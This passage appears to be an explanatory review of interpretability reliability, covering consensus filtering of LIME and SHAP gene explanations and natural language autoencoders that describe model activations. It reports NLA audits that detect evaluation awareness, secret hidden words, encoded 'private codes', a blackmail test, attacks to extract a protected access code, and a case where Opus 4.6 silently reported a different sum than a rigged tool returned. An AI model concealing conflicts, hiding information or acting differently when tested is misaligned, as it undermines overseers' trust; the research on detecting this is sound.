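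Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 divisions with strong regularisation and in none with weak regularisation. For CCK, the counts were 2 with strong regularisation and 87 with weak.

Bensmail then simulated 50 analysts, each combining the explanations of 100 models from ten divisions and ten regularisation strengths. The filter kept genes that were in the top 50 for a given share of those models. The table follows the genes typical only of the most strongly regularised models. LIME identified 11 such genes and SHAP identified seven.

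| Threshold | Genes kept (LIME) | Strong-regularisation genes kept (LIME) | Strong-regularisation genes kept (SHAP) | Share of the list found in the closest single model (LIME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 56 | 46% | 76% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 37 | 7% | 42% | 95% |
| 0.7 | 24 | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 11 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The loss at high thresholds follows from the analysts' settings. Only one of the ten regularisation strengths fell in the range where these genes are typical, so a gene that appears only in that range can't have a frequency above 0.1, however consistently the models there rank it. Averaging had a similar problem. When Bensmail centred the range on strong regularisation, the averaged explanations recovered 86% of the 11 genes, up from 27%.

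These genes are probably genuine for the models that rank them highly. In logistic regression, a gene's coefficient determines how much it changes the score, so a gene with a high SHAP score affects the output. The pattern also extends to boosted trees, which ranked 13 of 16 genes that were especially typical of strong regularisation in their top 50 in at least 70% of fits. When Bensmail pooled these trees with the logistic regression models and a set of neural networks, a threshold of 0.7 kept only six of the 16, so adding more kinds of model made the filter discard more genes.

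At a threshold of 0.7, at least one model had all 24 genes in its top 50. At 0.3, the list was a mixture that matched no trained model, and even the closest model was missing about a fifth of it. Averaging also produced mixtures. For 43 of the 50 analysts, the averaged list combined the genes typical of strong and weak regularisation more fully than any of the models averaged.

The filter left even less in the reconstructed gene study described earlier. A threshold of 0.7 kept four genes out of 22,835, and a threshold of 0.9 usually kept none. An analyst who gets an empty list can't tell whether no gene matters consistently or the threshold is too high.

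Correlated genes may cause much of this disagreement. When Bensmail compressed the data into uncorrelated components, the logistic regression explanations no longer split into groups. But compression also discards information, so Bensmail doesn't treat this result as proof.

### Grouping explanations before counting

An analyst can avoid some of these losses by sorting similar explanations into groups and applying the filter within each group. The loan example then has two groups, with the consensus sets {a, c} and {b, c}. Each set is sufficient for approval, and together they recover the whole rule.

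Real explanations seldom fall into such clear groups. Bensmail's LIME explanations formed two groups in all 100 splits of the data, but SHAP explanations of the same models formed two to six. The explanations changed gradually with regularisation strength, so any boundary between groups was partly arbitrary. The grouping procedure also found two groups on average after Bensmail shuffled the labels, which removed any real distinction between tumours and normal tissue for the models to learn.

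Grouping can also bring artefacts back. Suppose 5 of 100 runs return {z, c}, where z is an artefact. If those five runs form their own group, z appears in every run in the group and passes the filter. A minimum group size would remove z, but also a genuine alternative that the search rarely finds.

When a model has many independent sets of substitute features, grouping features works better than grouping whole explanations. A rule with ten independent pairs of substitutes has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal explanations, so 100 runs would mostly return different ones, whereas grouping features requires finding only the ten pairs.

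The sampled explanations can help identify these pairs, because substitutes tend not to appear together. In the loan example, every run includes exactly one of a and b. If two features were unrelated and each had a 50% chance of appearing in a run, the chance of seeing this pattern in every run across 20 runs would be about one in a million.

But features can also exclude each other because the list is short. When LIME is limited to five measurements, two artefacts that compete for the last place will rarely appear together. To tell substitutes from artefacts, the analyst can change feature a alone, b alone and then both. If only the joint change alters the output, they are substitutes. If even the joint change has no effect, they may be artefacts, or a third substitute may still be maintaining the output. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, so the analyst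 can use the pattern of appearances to choose which ones to test.

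## Are repeated claims in written explanations of a model's activations more reliable?

An explanation can also be a paragraph of text, whose features are its claims. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes such a paragraph about a single activation, the list of numbers a language model computes at one token and one layer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They found that the explanations often contain false claims, and they give more weight to a claim that recurs at several tokens.

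### How an NLA produces a description

An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the language model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which researchers measure by the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

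A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average activation every time scores 0.

Copies of the model write nonsense at first, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbaliser to imitate summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models. They showed Claude the beginnings of many texts and asked which features a language model would use to predict what came next. Claude never saw the activations, so its summaries were guesses based on the text. After this stage the NLAs explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and training on reconstruction raised this to between 60% and 80%.

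The verbaliser's training does not reward a description for being true. Its wording is also partly random, so a second run on the same activation can produce different claims.

### Counting claims over ten tokens

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested recurrence with an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6:

1. Generate a description at each of the last ten tokens of a text.
2. Have a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split the descriptions into claims and check each claim against the text.
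3. Take each claim from the last token's description and count how often it appears at the earlier tokens.

Recurring claims were more likely to be true, although the paper's text does not give the size of the difference. Haiku also misjudged some claims.

The ten descriptions each cover a different activation, so they are not repeated samples of one explanation. A claim can disappear from one token to the next because the verbaliser happened to leave it out or because the activation changed. The activations are also closely related, since each depends on all the text up to its token, and the first and last differ by only nine tokens of context. Because of this correlation, ten such descriptions provide less evidence than ten independent ones.

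Some true claims can't recur. For example, one of the texts breaks off partway through "Joseon", the name of a Korean dynasty. A description of the last token might correctly include this, but the same claim would be wrong at most earlier tokens. Such claims are probably common, because the researchers asked Claude to end every summary with a description of the last token.

### Broad themes and specific details

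Broad claims were true much more often than specific ones. A broad claim about the Korean text might be that it concerns historical records, while a specific claim might be that it quotes a certain king. In the Opus 4.6 test, about 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about finer details.

Broad claims should also recur more often, since a text's theme rarely changes within ten tokens. This alone could produce the result. Suppose an NLA makes 100 claims about themes and 100 about details, with the accuracy rates above, and that 80% of the claims about themes and 20% of those about details recur, whether or not they are true.

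| Type of claim | Number that recur | Share of these that are true | Number that don't recur | Share of these that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themes | 80 | 64% | 20 | 64% |
| Details | 20 | 24% | 80 | 24% |
| All claims | 100 | 56% | 100 | 32% |

Overall, recurring claims are true far more often than non-recurring ones, even though within each type they are equally likely to be true. The table's recurrence rates are invented, so it doesn't show that specificity explains the whole effect. Comparing recurring and non-recurring claims of the same specificity would settle this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could have done so, because they recorded the truth, specificity and recurrence of each claim.

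The count also depends on what qualifies as the same claim. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the text says a performer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, but a single description gives it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. If those names had come from three sampled explanations, counting exact names would discard all three. Counting the broader claim, that the text gives someone's real name, would keep that claim, which is true. The filter would have removed the wrong names, but the reader would still not know the right one.

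Rewarding true claims during training can have a similar effect. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward for claims that a judge could verify and a penalty for claims it could refute. Using this reward for only the last 50 training steps made the claims more accurate, but using it throughout a long training run made the descriptions vague and hedged.

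### Deleting or altering a claim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested claims by deleting them. If a claim reflects something in the activation, the reconstruction should get worse without it. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but relevant claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The results were noisy, and the researchers describe the reconstructor as only a weak check on individual claims.

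Deletion improves on counting because it uses the activation itself and can support a claim that appears at only one token. However, it can't separate a claim's details from its theme. Deleting "the text mentions King Jungjong" removes both the king's name and a sign that the text is about Korean history. If the text mentions a different Korean king, the claim is false but still useful for reconstruction.

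A stricter test changes a detail while leaving the theme in place. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran this test on 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA for the language model Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

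*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar contrast for whole descriptions. A score based on reconstruction ranked the true description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it ranked the true description above a fluent version with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. Good reconstruction therefore shows that a description fits its activation better than a description of another activation would, but it is weak evidence that any one claim in the description is true.

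Redundancy can hide a claim's effect here too. If three sentences in a description all indicate Korean history, the theme may look unimportant unless the analyst deletes all three together.

### When most claims are unsupported

Even if recurring claims are true more often than other claims, most of them can still be false. Lek and colleagues checked the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. They used a language model to split each description into claims and label each claim as supported by the text, contradicted by it, or unsupported. The last column of the table shows how many times more likely supported claims would have to be to recur than other claims for half of the recurring claims to be supported.

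| Model described | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description they take up | Times more likely to recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 12.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 4.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 3.2 |

If a share t of all claims are supported, and supported claims are r times as likely to recur as the others, the supported share of the recurring claims is

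r × t / (r × t + 1 − t)

For Gemma-3-27B, the supported share t is 0.237. If supported claims were twice as likely to recur as unsupported ones, keeping only recurring claims would raise that share from 24% to 38%. This would help, but an auditor who trusted every recurring claim would still be wrong about most of them.

These rates may overstate how badly the NLAs describe the models. The judge compared each claim with the text, so it could mark a correct claim about the word a model was about to produce as unsupported. The descriptions were also informative enough that another language model, reading only a description, chose the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time for all four released NLAs.

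Training for longer may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. They slowed this increase by training the reconstructor to recover each activation from a noisy copy and the description, which rewards information that can go unrewarded in the usual training.

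### Why the same false claim could recur

All the descriptions come from one verbaliser, so they share its learned tendencies. Suppose the initial summaries led it to associate Korean history with a particular royal chronicle. Given ten similar activations, it might name that chronicle ten times, even if the text never mentions it. This is the same built-in artefact as in the earlier 20-run example, and using more tokens would only make the false claim look more reliable.

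Lek and colleagues point to an experiment that tested how much the initial summaries matter. The researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B in the same way, except that one began with ordinary summaries and the other with summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. Another version of Claude then judged the accuracy of the NLAs' claims about 1,000 new texts.

| Initial summaries | Variance explained after training | Accurate claims before reconstruction training | Accurate claims after it |
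|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that began with false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the other, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training on reconstruction therefore did little to correct a bad starting point. However, the false summaries did contain some information, since Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly and many of its false statements were loosely related to the subject. The experiment also used a small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's standard setup.

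In a further, more encouraging test, the researchers added the same sentence, a call for the destruction of Carthage, to every initial summary. The verbaliser learned to repeat it in every description, so a recurrence filter would have kept it at any threshold. Reconstruction training then removed the sentence within 100 steps, probably because descriptions have a length limit and a sentence that never changes can't help distinguish activations.

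The false claims that remain after training are therefore more likely to be ones that change with the activation, which are harder to detect. An analyst can detect a fixed phrase by checking whether it also appears in descriptions of unrelated texts, but that check would miss a false claim that appears only in descriptions of texts about Korean history.

Dingeto found one way training can create such claims. When verbalisers and reconstructors were trained together using artificial texts with known content, private codes appeared in all five standard runs. A private code is false wording that the reconstruction depends on. For example, the pair might use "mirror" to represent a lamp. A mirror could then appear in the description of every token whose activation contained information about the lamp. Deleting the word would also make the reconstruction worse, so the false claim would pass both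 the recurrence test and the deletion test.

A separately trained reconstructor can expose these codes. When Dingeto used one, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. The problem was different in the released Qwen NLA, where much of the specific information seemed to be missing from the activations and the verbaliser may just have been filling in details.

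### Claims about the model itself

People use NLAs mainly to learn about a model's internal activity, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' recurrence test checked only claims about the input text. A claim with little support in the text can still be informative about the model. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the descriptions had repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian. The prompt gave little support for this, so a judge comparing the claim with the text would probably have rejected it. But the claim was a good clue to the model's behaviour. The researchers later found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language.

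Recurrence was useful in that investigation because the researchers could compare mentions of the reply's language with mentions of other foreign languages. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. Random mentions of foreign languages would not produce that difference.

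In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. A filter that kept only recurring claims would have dropped those references, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used where those references appeared as evidence that the model had registered the conflict at that point and had not planned to deceive beforehand.

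Claims about a model need to be tested on the model. Bazzani and Mossing marked the correct option in 30 multiple-choice questions and a wrong option in the next one. When Qwen3-8B got that question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether the answer changed. A judge then tried to tell from an NLA description whether the mark had influenced the model. Performance on this task did not improve after the first 100 training steps, or with changes to the NLA that helped on other tasks. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under different conditions. If so, counting claims over more tokens can't recover the missing information.

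Claims that predict what the model will write are easier to check than other claims. Bai, in *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* (2026), collected NLA descriptions at every token of prompts asking Qwen2.5-7B for a story, and found that 60.8% of their predictions about the story matched what the model wrote. Predictions from only the last two tokens matched about 62% of the time, so reading more positions did not make the average prediction more accurate. Bai did not test whether recurring predictions were more accurate than the rest. Some correct predictions could also have been guessed from the prompt, since a story about a lighthouse keeper is likely to contain a storm.

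### Flagging a transcript on one description in 50

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used almost the opposite of a recurrence filter to detect evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model represents its situation as a test. For each transcript, they generated descriptions at 50 random tokens from the model's responses and flagged the transcript if any description indicated awareness. This is equivalent to taking the union of the 50 descriptions, or using a recurrence threshold of 0.02 (1 in 50).

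The rule suits a signal that appears at only a few tokens. If 5% of descriptions mention a test, 50 independent draws will include at least one such description 92% of the time, while a threshold of 0.7 would almost never flag the transcript. But if 1% of descriptions wrongly mention a test, the rule will also flag about 39% of ordinary transcripts.

The researchers therefore applied the rule to 50 ordinary transcripts from Anthropic staff using the company's coding tool for comparison. It flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. The rule flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested.

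Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary and recommend using it only to compare conditions. The rate of detected awareness changed as expected when they varied the conditions. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The rule also missed cases in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail. It detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in words, apparently because the relevant passage was short and the randomly chosen tokens often fell outside it.

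In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) measured how rare useful descriptions can be. They generated 4.7 million descriptions, one for each token of their transcripts. On three of four datasets, 1.3% to 30% of the descriptions mentioned the threat an auditor would be looking for.

One dataset used models trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. Different models processed the same text, which did not contain the word, so the verbaliser could not have worked it out from the text alone. The descriptions named the model's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time. A recurrence threshold of 0.7 would discard the secret word, but comparing the models makes it easy to identify.

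Frequent mentions can be less informative. The fourth dataset contained attacks that people wrote to hijack a model instructed to protect an access code. Between 68% and 86% of the descriptions appeared to concern the threat, but such descriptions were less common inside the attack than outside it. A model that was just following its instructions to protect the code also produced matching descriptions.

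No single frequency threshold works for every signal. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions mentioned a secret word far more often at the start of a model's reply than elsewhere. When a model invented a fact, descriptions were about equally likely to indicate the invention at any point in the invented passage. A count over that passage would detect the invention, but the same count over a whole reply could miss the secret word.

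### Sampling the same activation again

The ten-token test would be easier to interpret if the verbaliser also described a single activation several times. Only its random choice of words would vary between those descriptions, so the share that include a claim would show how consistently the verbaliser makes it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came close to testing whether repeated claims are more reliable. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but told it in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. They sampled five descriptions of the activation at a single token, changed "reward" to "penalty" in each, and passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. Adding the average difference between the reconstructions to the model's activation made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. This is good evidence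 that the activation carried information about the reward and that the information affected the answer. But they used the five descriptions to calculate an average change, and did not check whether the claims that recurred in them were more often true.

A direct test would sample perhaps 20 descriptions of each activation, count how often each claim appears, and compare the accuracy of frequent and rare claims that are equally specific. NLA training already produces much of the data, because it usually generates several descriptions of each activation to compare their rewards. Bazzani and Mossing used groups of eight.

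Resampling would reveal claims that the verbaliser makes only occasionally, but not those it makes out of habit. Training a second NLA from different initial summaries would help to find the habitual ones. If both NLAs mentioned the same royal chronicle, the claim would be less likely to come from the initial summaries. But both verbalisers would start as copies of the same language model, so they could share a mistaken association from its original training.
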